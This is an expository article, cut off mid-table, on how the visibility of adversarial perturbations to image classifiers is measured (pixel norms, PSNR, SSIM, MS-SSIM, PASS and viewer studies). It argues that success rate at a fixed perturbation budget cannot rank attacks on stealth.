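# Measuring the Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Examples, and Why Attack Comparisons Need It

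## Background: attacks, pixel norms and image quality scores

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it while a person would still label it correctly. The classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label with a confidence. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical case. A network labels a photograph "ice bear" with 85.8% confidence. An attack, the procedure that computes the alteration, then changes the pixel values slightly, and the network labels the result "dishwasher" with 100% confidence. A person can hardly tell the two images apart.

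An attack is meant to fool the classifier without being noticed. These goals conflict because stronger changes usually fool the classifier more often but are easier to see, as Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey, *Beyond Vulnerabilities*.

The agreed measure of how well an attack fools a classifier is the attack success rate, or fooling rate, which is the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels. This rate depends on which images are counted. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, count a success whenever the classifier's label differs from the one it gave before the attack, even if that earlier label was wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who accepts any wrong label needs to change nothing in the other 20%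 of cases. Researchers also use several competing measures of how noticeable an attack's changes are, but have not agreed on one.

### Types of attack

A white-box attacker has full access to the network's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Attacks can be targeted, meaning they must produce one chosen wrong label, or untargeted, meaning any wrong label will do. For image quality, the most important distinction is the one *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) draws between restricted and unrestricted attacks. Restricted attacks keep the change small according to a pixel norm, usually under a fixed cap called the perturbation budget and written epsilon. Unrestricted attacks have no such limit.

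The best-known restricted attacks use the gradient, which measures, for each pixel value, how the network's error would change if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once and moves every value by epsilon in whichever direction raises the error. The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), takes many small steps and, after each one, brings any value that has moved more than epsilon from the original back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same loop. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from many random starting points within the budget and argued that it is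 about as strong as a gradient-based attack can be.

Other attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the border between two labels as locally flat, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the label changes. Its changes were about five times smaller on average than those of FGSM, and more than ten times smaller on large photographs. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs a slower search that weighs the size of the change against success at fooling the network. It has a version for each of three norms. In one extreme case, it fooled a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

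Sparse attacks, such as the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), the one-pixel attack and SparseFool, alter very few pixels but may alter those a great deal. "Saliency" in JSMA refers to a pixel's influence on the network, not to visual saliency, which is how strongly a region draws the human eye. Modas and colleagues describe the changes made by sparse attacks as usually quite perceptible. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, made them less perceptible by confining them to regions that already vary a lot and keeping them away from straight edges.

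The Square Attack of Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) recolours randomly placed squares of the image without using gradients, and keeps a change only if it moves the classifier's scores towards a misclassification. The perturbation stays within an ordinary norm budget. The attack's most common version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, so its perturbation looks quite unlike the fine noise of BIM.

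Generator-based attacks train a second network, the generator, to produce the alteration. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented AdvGAN, which also trains a network to tell altered images from real ones. This pushes the generator towards realistic results. Training takes time, but the generator can then process 1,000 images in under a hundredth of a second, while optimisation-based attacks take hours.

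Recolouring attacks preserve shapes and change colours, often by a lot. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image. ReColorAdv, from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), changes every pixel of a given colour to the same new colour, and the result depends heavily on how the attacker represents colour. One example image has bright green blotches when the attack works on red, green and blue values, but looks far more realistic when it works in a colour space designed to match human vision. ColorFool leaves the colours of people unchanged, keeps those of sky, water and vegetation within natural ranges, and recolours everything else freely. Diffusion attacks use a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. An attacker can slightly change the model's internal representation of a photograph and have the model redraw the scene, which may change almost every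 pixel while preserving the content.

### Pixel norms and PSNR

To a computer, a colour image is a list of n numbers, three for each pixel. Write x for the original and x′ for the altered version. The three usual norms measure the difference as follows:

L0 = the number of pixels at which x and x′ differ

L2 = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

L∞ = the largest value of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

L0 is the number of altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. Some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 in one paper is 16/255, or about 0.063, in another.

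Engineers who work on image compression more often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference per value:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( MAX² / MSE )

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, 1 or 255 depending on the scale. A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and 8-bit photographs typically score between 30 and 50 dB after ordinary lossy compression.

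The sum in the MSE is the square of L2, so MSE = L2²/n. Substituting that gives

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀( MAX · √n / L2 )

At a fixed image size, MAX and n are constants, so PSNR falls as L2 rises, by about 6 dB for each doubling of L2. The two measures therefore put any set of altered images of one size in exactly the same order, and a paper that reports both gives no more evidence of invisibility than if it reported one. This equivalence holds for individual images but can fail for averages. Suppose one attack produces L2 changes of 1 and 9 on two images and another produces 4.5 on both. The first has the worse mean L2 (5 against 4.5) but the better mean PSNR, by about 3.5 dB, because PSNR is logarithmic and the one very small change raises the mean sharply.

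The norms can differ widely in how they measure a change. Shifting every value in a 299 × 299 pixel image by 4/255, on the 0-to-1 scale, gives an L0 of 89,401 (every pixel), an L∞ of 0.016, an L2 of 8.12 and a PSNR of 36.1 dB. Turning 22 black pixels white in the same image instead gives an L0 of 22 and an L∞ of 1, the maximum, but the same L2 and PSNR to the precision given.

### How a small norm came to mean "invisible"

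Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would produce a chosen wrong label, and got one network to label a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich". They measured distortion as a root mean square, L2/√n, which allows comparison across image sizes. The average over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. They judged such changes imperceptible by eye, without running a viewing test.

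Goodfellow and colleagues gave a physical argument a year later. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. Their best-known demonstration, at an epsilon of 0.007, stays close to this limit. But the same paper uses an epsilon of 0.25 on handwritten digits because people can still read them. That is a much weaker standard, since a digit can be legible under obvious grey noise.

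Kurakin and colleagues also judged by eye, capping epsilon at 16 out of 255 because such changes are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)". Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work that treated pixel norms as reasonable approximations of perceptual distance, but added that no distance metric perfectly measures human similarity judgements, and left the search for a good one to future work. Mądry and colleagues took a cap on L∞ as a "natural notion" and likewise named better notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for research. By 2019 Fezza and colleagues were arguing that the norms track human judgement poorly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject by pairing a very small norm with two pictures that look identical to the human eye.

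### Scoring with and without the original

Full-reference metrics score an altered image by comparing it with the original. They include PSNR, the pixel norms, structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and newer metrics that compare the two images through the features of a neural network. No-reference metrics estimate how good the altered image looks without using the original. Researchers who test attacks always have the original, so they mostly use full-reference metrics, although someone who sees the image on a website usually doesn't have the original.

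Fidelity is how closely an image matches its original to a viewer, while quality, in the broad sense, is how good the image looks on its own. Fezza and colleagues argue that fidelity is the right notion for adversarial examples. For an attack that adds faint noise, the distinction hardly matters, since visible noise lowers both.

The difference between looking natural and looking unchanged matters a good deal for recolouring. A brown curtain that has turned green may look entirely natural, but anyone with the original in view would spot the change at once. This is presumably how *Natural Color Fool* (2022) can describe unrestricted attacks as changing an image significantly while remaining imperceptible to humans. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues are more explicit. They call a change unnoticeable if shapes and layout look the same as in the original and the colours look natural. An image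 can meet that standard and still have a poor PSNR.

### Checking a score against people

A metric is useful only so far as it predicts what people see, and researchers test this by collecting ratings. Fezza and colleagues, for example, showed viewers each altered image beside its original and asked for a grade from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The average of the grades for one image is its mean opinion score (MOS). With N viewers, and sᵢⱼ as the grade that viewer i gives to image j,

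MOSⱼ = (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢⱼ

The researchers then compute how well the metric's scores agree with the MOS across all the images. The Pearson linear correlation coefficient (PLCC) measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For metric scores a with mean ā, and opinion scores b with mean b̄,

PLCC = Σ (aⱼ − ā)(bⱼ − b̄) / √( Σ (aⱼ − ā)² · Σ (bⱼ − b̄)² )

A PLCC of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none. Few metrics relate linearly to ratings, however. Ratings stop at 1 and 5 while L2 can keep growing, so the relation tends to bend at the ends. Researchers therefore often fit an S-shaped logistic curve first and correlate the MOS with the curve's predictions. The curve in Fezza and colleagues' study has five free parameters. Fitting them to the same ratings used to evaluate the metric somewhat inflates every metric's PLCC, and PLCC values from studies that fitted different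 curves are not strictly comparable.

The Spearman rank-order correlation coefficient (SROCC) avoids the problem by using only the order of the images. With m images, no ties, and d as the difference between an image's two ranks,

SROCC = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / ( m · (m² − 1) )

Here are five invented images, all 299 × 299 pixels, ranked from least to most damaged:

| Image | MOS | PSNR (dB) | L2 | Rank by MOS | Rank by PSNR or L2 |
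|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 44 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4.1 | 38 | 6.5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3.2 | 39 | 5.8 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2.5 | 31 | 14.6 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1.4 | 27 | 23.1 | 5 | 5 |

Viewers prefer B to C, but PSNR ranks C above B. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their squares sum to 2 and SROCC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. For L2 it is −0.90, negative only because a larger L2 means more damage, and papers usually drop the sign. PLCC, with no curve fitted, is 0.95 for PSNR and −0.94 for L2. The magnitudes differ because the logarithm in PSNR changes the spacing of the scores but not their order.

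The same thing happens with real ratings. Fezza and colleagues cropped all their images to one size, so PSNR and L2 must have the same SROCC, which is 0.958 in their results. The PLCC values still differ after the logistic fit, at 0.962 for PSNR and 0.914 for L2.

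## Why success rate at a fixed budget does not rank attacks

Researchers usually compare a new attack with older ones by giving them all the same perturbation budget and reporting each one's success rate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues criticise this practice in work on transfer attacks in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023). In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target network, so they compute the perturbation on their own network, called the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the target. The usual budget for these attacks is an L∞ cap of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

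One reason to compare attacks at a shared budget is that larger changes fool classifiers more often. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports results for a conventional attack computed on one network and tried on another. The attack succeeded on 5.2% of images with a budget of 4, 15.4% with a budget of 8 and 43.4% with a budget of 16. Over the same range, structural similarity to the original (1 means identical) fell from 0.86 to 0.79 to 0.60.

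A fair comparison of attacks has to hold the size of the change fixed, but two changes under the same cap can look very different. An attack with a higher success rate may also do more visible damage, and two attacks with equal success rates may differ greatly in how their images look. The attack with the highest success rate would be the best one if a shared cap made the changes about equally visible, as researchers assume.

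### Equal scores for different-looking changes

Take a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with no values close to 0 or 255. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Raise or lower each one by 8, choosing the direction at random. The mean squared error is 8² = 64, so

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / 64 ) ≈ 30.1 dB

L2 = 8 · √150,528 ≈ 3,104

Changing only one value in sixteen, but by 32, also gives a mean squared error of 64, because the squared error is 1,024 at 9,408 values and zero elsewhere. Raising every value by 8 gives 64 too, and makes the whole photograph slightly brighter.

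| Change | L∞ | L2 | PSNR (dB) | Likely appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value up or down by 8 at random | 8 | 3,104 | 30.1 | Fine grain |
| One value in sixteen by 32 | 32 | 3,104 | 30.1 | Scattered specks |
| Every value up by 8 | 8 | 3,104 | 30.1 | A slightly brighter photograph |

An L2 budget that allows one of these changes allows all of them. An L∞ cap of 8 rules out the specks but allows both the grain and the brightening, which match on every measure in the table. There are 2 to the power of 150,528 ways to choose plus or minus 8 for each value, and all of them have the same L∞, L2 and PSNR. A gradient attack looks for a pattern that raises the network's error, and the budget does not steer it towards patterns that people find hard to see. Threshold experiments also show that viewers detect some directions of change at much smaller sizes than others.

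Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021), in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, illustrate the problem with two noisy copies of one photograph. Both have a PSNR of 19.46 dB, equivalent to a large root-mean-square change of about 27 steps out of 255. In one copy the noise is random and evenly spread, and the grain is obvious. In the other they fitted the noise to the photograph's local features, and it is far harder to see. This is a single example chosen to make the point, not the result of a viewing test.

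Their experiments show a similar split between scores. They ran HSJA, a black-box attack that uses only the labels the target network returns, with 12,000 queries per image. When the attack minimised the L2 norm, its images had a PSNR of 27.0 dB and a structural similarity of 0.55. They then minimised a distance that weights each pixel by whether it lies in a smooth area, on an edge or in texture, because people notice noise most easily in smooth areas. PSNR worsened to 25.1 dB, but structural similarity improved to 0.80, so which version has the smaller change depends on the score.

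### Many attacks under one cap

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran 23 transfer attacks, with PGD as a baseline, all under an L∞ cap of 16. This cap limits the largest change but not the number of values that reach it, and PSNR ranged from 24.2 to 28.1 dB. The lowest PSNR possible under the cap is about 24.0 dB, when every value changes by 16. CDA, a generator-based attack, had the lowest PSNR and therefore used almost the whole allowance, while PGD's average PSNR corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10.

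Other measures also varied widely. LPIPS, which compares the two images through the features of a neural network and is lower for closer matches, ranged from 0.175 for PGD to 0.400 for another generator-based attack. The order of the attacks also depended on the measure. An attack called RFA had one of the worst PSNRs (24.5 dB) but the best structural similarity, ahead of PGD. Its changes are mostly smooth, a little like the brightening in the example above, so they leave shapes and textures largely intact.

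The researchers then asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of altered images and say which of the two looked better, or whether they looked similar. The generator-based attacks came out worst. Some of these were also the most successful attacks in the comparison, so ranking by success rate would put them near the top. The study used only ten original photographs, and the students already knew about adversarial examples, so they may have spotted damage that most people would miss.

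In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test of whether attacks with the same cap are equally visible. They used four attacks on models that answer questions about images, all with a cap of 16. Ten viewers each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack. The researchers falsely told the viewers that exactly half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

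| Attack | Share of its images that viewers picked |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

If the four attacks had been equally visible, all four figures would be near 50%. AnyAttack's images stood out clearly. The two versions of M-Attack did not differ meaningfully, since the figure for each has a spread of 8 to 10 points.

These percentages measure how visible each attack was relative to the others, not how often viewers detected it. Viewers had to pick 20 images whatever they saw, so the four figures must average 50%, and a less visible attack scores low partly because AnyAttack's images used up so many of the picks. To measure detection, the researchers ran a separate experiment that mixed 25 M-Attack-V2 images with 25 untouched ones. At a cap of 16, viewers identified 42% of the altered images and correctly passed 98% of the untouched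 ones. At a cap of 8, the figures were 27% and 93%. So M-Attack-V2 did well in the forced choice even though viewers could spot about two in five of its images at a cap of 16.

### Changing the look while keeping the success rate

Attacks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say why one attack's examples look worse than another's. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) ran a cleaner test in *Perception Improvement for Free*, keeping each attack's method of finding a direction and varying only where and how strongly it applied the perturbation.

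They started from three attacks, FGSM, MI-FGSM and DIM, with a uniform cap of 14. MI-FGSM takes several steps and carries over part of the direction from earlier ones. DIM does the same and also applies random transformations to the image. They computed all the changes on one network and tested them on six others, three of them hardened by training on adversarial examples.

They then built two reshaped versions of each attack. The first gives each pixel its own limit, taken from a model of the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that viewers detect at a set rate. The limit is higher in dark areas and in busy texture. The second splits the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. It changes each wave according to an estimate of how much change in that wave people can see. The researchers adjusted the strength of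 both versions until the average success rate matched or slightly exceeded the original attack's.

Ten volunteers rated 50 images from each method. They saw each altered image beside its original for two seconds and graded it from 1 (bad and very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). The table gives the average success rate, then the mean opinion score.

| Attack | Uniform cap | Limits per pixel | Limits per wave pattern |
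|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.8%, 1.79 | 27.8%, 2.88 | 29.8%, 3.79 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.6%, 2.12 | 38.8%, 3.17 | 39.5%, 3.80 |
| DIM | 49.5%, 2.15 | 50.3%, 3.15 | 50.5%, 3.58 |

Reshaping raised the ratings by between 1 and 2 points on a five-point scale without lowering average success. The three versions of DIM have nearly the same success rate, yet volunteers rated one near "poor" and another between "fair" and "good". Under the uniform cap, DIM succeeded almost twice as often as FGSM and its images rated slightly better, so a stronger attack doesn't have to look worse.

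Wang and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, lowering the cap of each original attack until its images matched the reshaped ones on a feature-similarity metric, then comparing success rates. The reshaped versions with per-pixel limits succeeded more often than the originals by 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points, and those with limits per wave pattern by 10.1 to 13.1 points. The matching relied on the metric, not on the volunteers.

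The reshaped attacks, however, exceed the cap of 14. Wang and colleagues' formula gives a limit of at least 17 in a smooth black area, and they multiplied the limits by 2.2 or more, so a pixel value there could change by about 37. Requiring all attacks to stay within the same L∞ cap would disqualify the better-looking images.

The attacks also differ in which networks they fool, which the averages don't show. DIM fooled the three ordinary networks 63% to 74% of the time, while its wave-pattern version fooled them 52% to 61%. On the three hardened networks, the wave-pattern version did better, fooling them 43% to 49% of the time compared with about 32% for DIM. Their success was therefore equal only on this mix of targets. The paper also doesn't report how much the ten volunteers disagreed, though a gap of a full point or more would probably remain with a larger panel.

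### Comparing attacks at equal success

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that almost all their transfer attacks scored worse than PGD on image quality, and that the more successful ones tended to score worst. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, argue that the fixed cap creates this pattern, which might otherwise suggest that strong attacks are strong because they do more visible damage. Some of their own results at a cap of 16 are below.

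| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 0.155 |
| MI-FGSM | 43% | 0.289 |
| MDCSMEF | 81% | 0.214 |
| OPS | 96% | 0.293 |

At a cap of 16, PGD's images look cleanest, but the attack fails on two images in three. Higher success doesn't always mean worse image quality, since MDCSMEF beats MI-FGSM on both. Dai and colleagues then ran the attacks at caps from 2 to 32 and plotted success against image quality. The stronger attacks reached PGD's 32% success rate at much smaller caps, where they scored better than PGD on the quality metrics. PGD's images therefore look cleanest at a cap of 16 mostly because the attack is weaker.

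They also showed that perceptual quality can improve under the same cap. Gradient attacks tend to push a large share of values to the limit, which produces visible speckle. Adding a penalty against this to MI-FGSM reduced its LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and slightly raised its success rate, from 42.9% to 44.2%. The largest single change was usually still 16, so the L∞ norm did not reflect the improvement. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, offer a related explanation for wasted distortion. Some images lie close to the border between two labels and need only a small push, while others need a large one, so treating them all alike adds distortion that contributes little to success.

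Dai and colleagues did not test their images on human viewers, and they acknowledge that their metrics are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. Their success rates are also averages over eight networks, including the surrogate. If PGD fools the surrogate every time, its success rate on the seven unseen networks is about 22%.

Ranking attacks by appearance alone would be no better. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight viewers saw one image at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of untouched images to be original, compared with 57% of images from DiffAttack, which works through a diffusion model, and 11.5% and 19.2% of those from two attacks that change pixels directly. But DiffAttack had a low success rate. The panel was small, and the paper presents its result only as a rough indication.

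### What a fixed budget is good for

Viewers do not always notice differences between attacks. *Face-Off* (2020), a study of altering face photographs to defeat face recognition, compared L∞ and L2 versions of the same attack. Fifty participants each judged 20 pairs. They slightly preferred the L2 version, choosing it 532 times and the L∞ version 468 times, a difference that the paper reports as not significant (p = 0.15). Treating all 1,000 choices as independent would give a p of about 0.04, so the reported figure presumably accounts for each participant having made 20 of them.

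A small enough cap can also keep any change nearly invisible. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) concerns changes to images that stop a generative model from learning to imitate them. Twenty-six volunteers saw pairs of face images side by side and tried to pick the altered one. At a cap of 4, they did no better than chance. White-box attacks often succeed at caps this small, where assuming equal visibility does little harm. Transfer attacks usually need a larger cap, as the 5.2% success rate at a cap of 4 illustrates.

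The strongest reason to keep norm budgets has nothing to do with visibility. A norm is exact, takes a fraction of a second to compute and gives everyone the same answer. It also defines a set of images precisely enough to prove things about all of them. Suppose a classifier with two labels computes a score s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b and chooses the first label when the score is positive. If each value of x can change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most ε · Σ |wᵢ|. So whenever

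s(x) > ε · Σ |wᵢ|

no change within the budget can flip the label. Deep networks need more elaborate bounds, but a proof of their robustness has the same form. Nobody can yet write down a comparable definition of "all images that a person would take for the original", so nobody can prove anything exact about that set.

In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the structural similarity between adversarial and clean images averages 0.85 at a cap of 8, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32. The paper describes the images at the two larger caps as "bounded, worst-case perturbations" and does not call them imperceptible.

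Success rate alone is enough to test a claim that a classifier withstands every change up to a given cap, because one successful attack within the cap refutes the claim, however distorted the image looks. It is also enough to compare classifiers on the same set of altered images, because the changes are equally visible in each case. If only software handles the images, how they look to a person may not matter.

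Success rate at a fixed budget is not enough to rank attacks that have to get past a human viewer, or to support a claim that one attack is stealthier than another. Both need a measure of visible damage alongside the success rate, ideally over a range of budgets, as in the plots by Dai and colleagues. Unrestricted attacks have no common budget, so *SCOOTER* (2025) compares them using human ratings.

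## Structural similarity: the formula and what it rewards

Grain, scattered specks and a slight brightening can all have the same PSNR, as the worked example in the last section showed. Structural similarity (SSIM) is the most widely used attempt to tell such changes apart. Wang, Bovik and colleagues developed it in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004) as a general-purpose measure of image quality and tested it against viewers' ratings of compressed photographs. This was nine years before the term "adversarial examples" appeared. They assumed that people look at a picture mainly to extract the structure of the scene, meaning the pattern that neighbouring pixels form. A change should therefore lower the score more if it damages that pattern.

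They illustrated this with five altered versions of a photograph of a boat, each with a mean squared error of about 210, or a PSNR of 24.9 dB.

| Change to the photograph | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Brightness shifted throughout | 0.990 |
| Contrast stretched | 0.917 |
| Random black and white specks | 0.775 |
| Blur | 0.705 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.695 |

Wang, Bovik and colleagues describe the contrast-stretched boat as having very high quality because it preserves the scene's structure, even though anyone can easily see that it differs from the original. The same image would be unsuitable for an attacker who needs the change to go unnoticed.

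### From small windows to one score

SSIM compares the two images one small window at a time. The standard window is 11 × 11 pixels and moves across the image pixel by pixel. Pixels near the window's centre count more, with weights that follow a bell curve.

For each window position, write μ and μ′ for the mean brightness in the original and the altered image, and σ² and σ′² for the variances, which measure how much brightness varies within the window. Write cov for the covariance, which is large when both windows are bright and dark in the same places. Three terms compare brightness (luminance), contrast and structure:

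l = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

c = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

s = (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

The term l equals 1 when the two means match, and c equals 1 when the two spreads match. Apart from its constant, s is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two windows. The window's score is the product l · c · s. Setting C₃ to half of C₂ makes the numerator of c exactly twice the denominator of s, so the two cancel and leave

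SSIM = [ (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁) ] · [ (2cov + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂) ]

The image's score is the average of its window scores. Only identical images score 1, and a window whose pattern has reversed, with dark where there was light, can score below zero.

The constants are C₁ = (0.01 · 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 · 255)² ≈ 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. They stop the fractions from becoming unstable when a window is very dark or very flat. Without C₂, a perfectly flat window would score 0 after even faint noise was added. Wang, Bovik and colleagues call their choice of 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that it made little difference on their compressed images. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the constants are 0.0001 and 0.0009. A program that keeps the 8-bit constants on this scale will give almost every image a score close to 1.

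### Four patches with the same error

Subtracting each half of the formula from 1 gives the score that the window loses:

1 − l = (μ − μ′)² / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

1 − c · s = (σ² + σ′² − 2cov) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

The two numerators add up to the mean squared error within the window. SSIM therefore starts from the same error as PSNR, but splits it into a shift in average brightness and everything else. It divides the brightness part by the squared brightness, which is usually very large, and the rest by the local variance, which can be tiny.

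Four patches have a mean of 128, and every pixel in them is changed by 8. In three of the patches, the change is random noise, up or down, so it adds 64 to the variance and leaves the covariance with the original equal to the original variance. In the fourth, every pixel gets brighter. The mean squared error is 64 in all four.

| Patch | Change | Score lost | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (variance 0) | Noise | 64 / 122.5 | 0.48 |
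| Light texture (variance 100) | Noise | 64 / 322.5 | 0.80 |
| Strong texture (variance 1,600) | Noise | 64 / 3,322.5 | 0.98 |
| Any texture | Brighter by 8 | 64 / 34,886.5 | 0.998 |

The three noise rows imitate contrast masking, in which a busy texture hides noise that would stand out on a plain wall. The last row is meant to imitate Weber's law, which holds that the smallest brightness change people notice is roughly proportional to the starting brightness. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) connects l to this law by showing that if the altered mean is μ(1 + Λ) and C₁ is negligible, l depends only on the relative change Λ. Here Λ is 8/128, or 6.25%.

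An attack therefore scores well on SSIM if it puts its changes into texture or makes them smooth. FGSM does neither, because it changes every pixel value by the same amount, in clear sky as much as in grass. RFA's changes are smooth, which explains its high structural similarity in the last section.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020) disputes that SSIM models vision at all. Weber's law and masking describe how well people see something against its background within one image, whereas SSIM compares two separate images. The objection is strong for brightness, since a viewer who sees only the brighter photograph has no darker one to compare it with. It seems weaker for noise, because noise added to a texture is seen against that texture. The paper also recounts earlier work that found SSIM, without its constants, to be almost a function of the local mean squared error, which is unsurprising given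 the rearranged formula. When one kind of noise is added to one photograph in growing amounts, the variances of the original stay the same, so SSIM and PSNR will normally rank the results alike. SSIM adds information mainly when the kind of change or its location differs.

### Several scales, and several versions

Whether people see fine noise depends on how far away they sit and how small the pixels are, but SSIM's 11 × 11 window doesn't adjust for either. *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, 2003) addressed this with MS-SSIM, which blurs both images and halves their size four times to give five scales. It computes c and s at every scale but l only at the coarsest, then raises each scale's result to a power and multiplies them. From finest to coarsest, the powers are 0.045, 0.286, 0.300, 0.236 and 0.133.

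These powers came from eight viewers, one of them an author of the paper. They looked at small greyscale images, each distorted at a single scale, and picked one image from each of the five scales so that all five looked equally good. The finest scale has the least influence, which matters for adversarial noise because much of it varies from one pixel to the next.

On the flat patch, averaging 2 × 2 blocks of independent noise cuts its variance to a quarter, so the score rises from 0.48 at full size to 0.79 at half size, then to 0.94, 0.98 and nearly 1 at the next three scales. Raising the five scores to the powers above and multiplying them gives an MS-SSIM of about 0.88. A paper that reports MS-SSIM instead of SSIM can make the same noise look far milder.

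Plain SSIM scores can also differ between programs. The original recommendation was to shrink any image whose shorter side exceeds 256 pixels, and Wang, Bovik and colleagues halved their own test images before scoring them. Some programs shrink large images and others don't, so the same noise on a flat region could score 0.48 in one and 0.79 in another. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared a dozen common implementations, which also differ in window shape and in how they treat image borders, and called the result a "bendable ruler". An SSIM value in an attack paper means little unless the paper names the program and any resizing.

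### PASS: aligning the images first

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) introduced the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS), one of the first scores designed specifically for adversarial images, in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. They argued that attack papers required changes to be imperceptible but never defined the requirement, and that it should rest on the just noticeable difference instead of a pixel norm. They then relaxed the requirement, since a slightly shifted or rotated photograph may differ noticeably from the original and still be a plausible picture of the same thing, which a network ought to get right. In their example of face verification, an operator accepts a face from a new angle but would be suspicious of a very noisy one.

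PASS has two steps. It first looks for the homography that best lines up the altered image with the original. A homography is a single transformation of the whole image that can shift, rotate, scale, shear or tilt it, as if the picture were a flat sheet seen from another position. The search maximises a correlation that ignores overall brightness and contrast, so a lighting difference does not disturb the alignment. The second step computes SSIM on the aligned pair:

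PASS(x′, x) = SSIM( ψ(x′), x )

where ψ is the homography. An altered image counts as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong and its PASS is at least some threshold τ. In one of their examples, FGSM makes a network label a goldfish "starfish", but they count the attempt as a failure because the PASS is too low.

Shifting a checkerboard of single black and white pixels by one pixel inverts it, and SSIM falls to about −0.996, nearly the lowest possible value. Correct alignment would bring the score back to almost 1. But a homography can undo large movements as well as small ones, so a photograph rotated by 20 degrees could score close to 1 even though anyone would notice the rotation. A homography cannot undo local warping, such as one stretched eyebrow, because one transformation has to fit the whole image. Most norm-bounded attacks don't move anything, so for them PASS should be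 nearly the same as SSIM.

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult left τ open, saying that it may vary with the network and the dataset. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, set it at 0.95. Using 1,000 photographs of celebrities, they attacked networks that detect 40 facial attributes, such as lipstick or a beard. They compared FGSM with their own attack, FFA, which follows the gradient itself instead of only its sign. The table gives the share of correct answers that each attack could flip at each minimum PASS.

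| Attack | No minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
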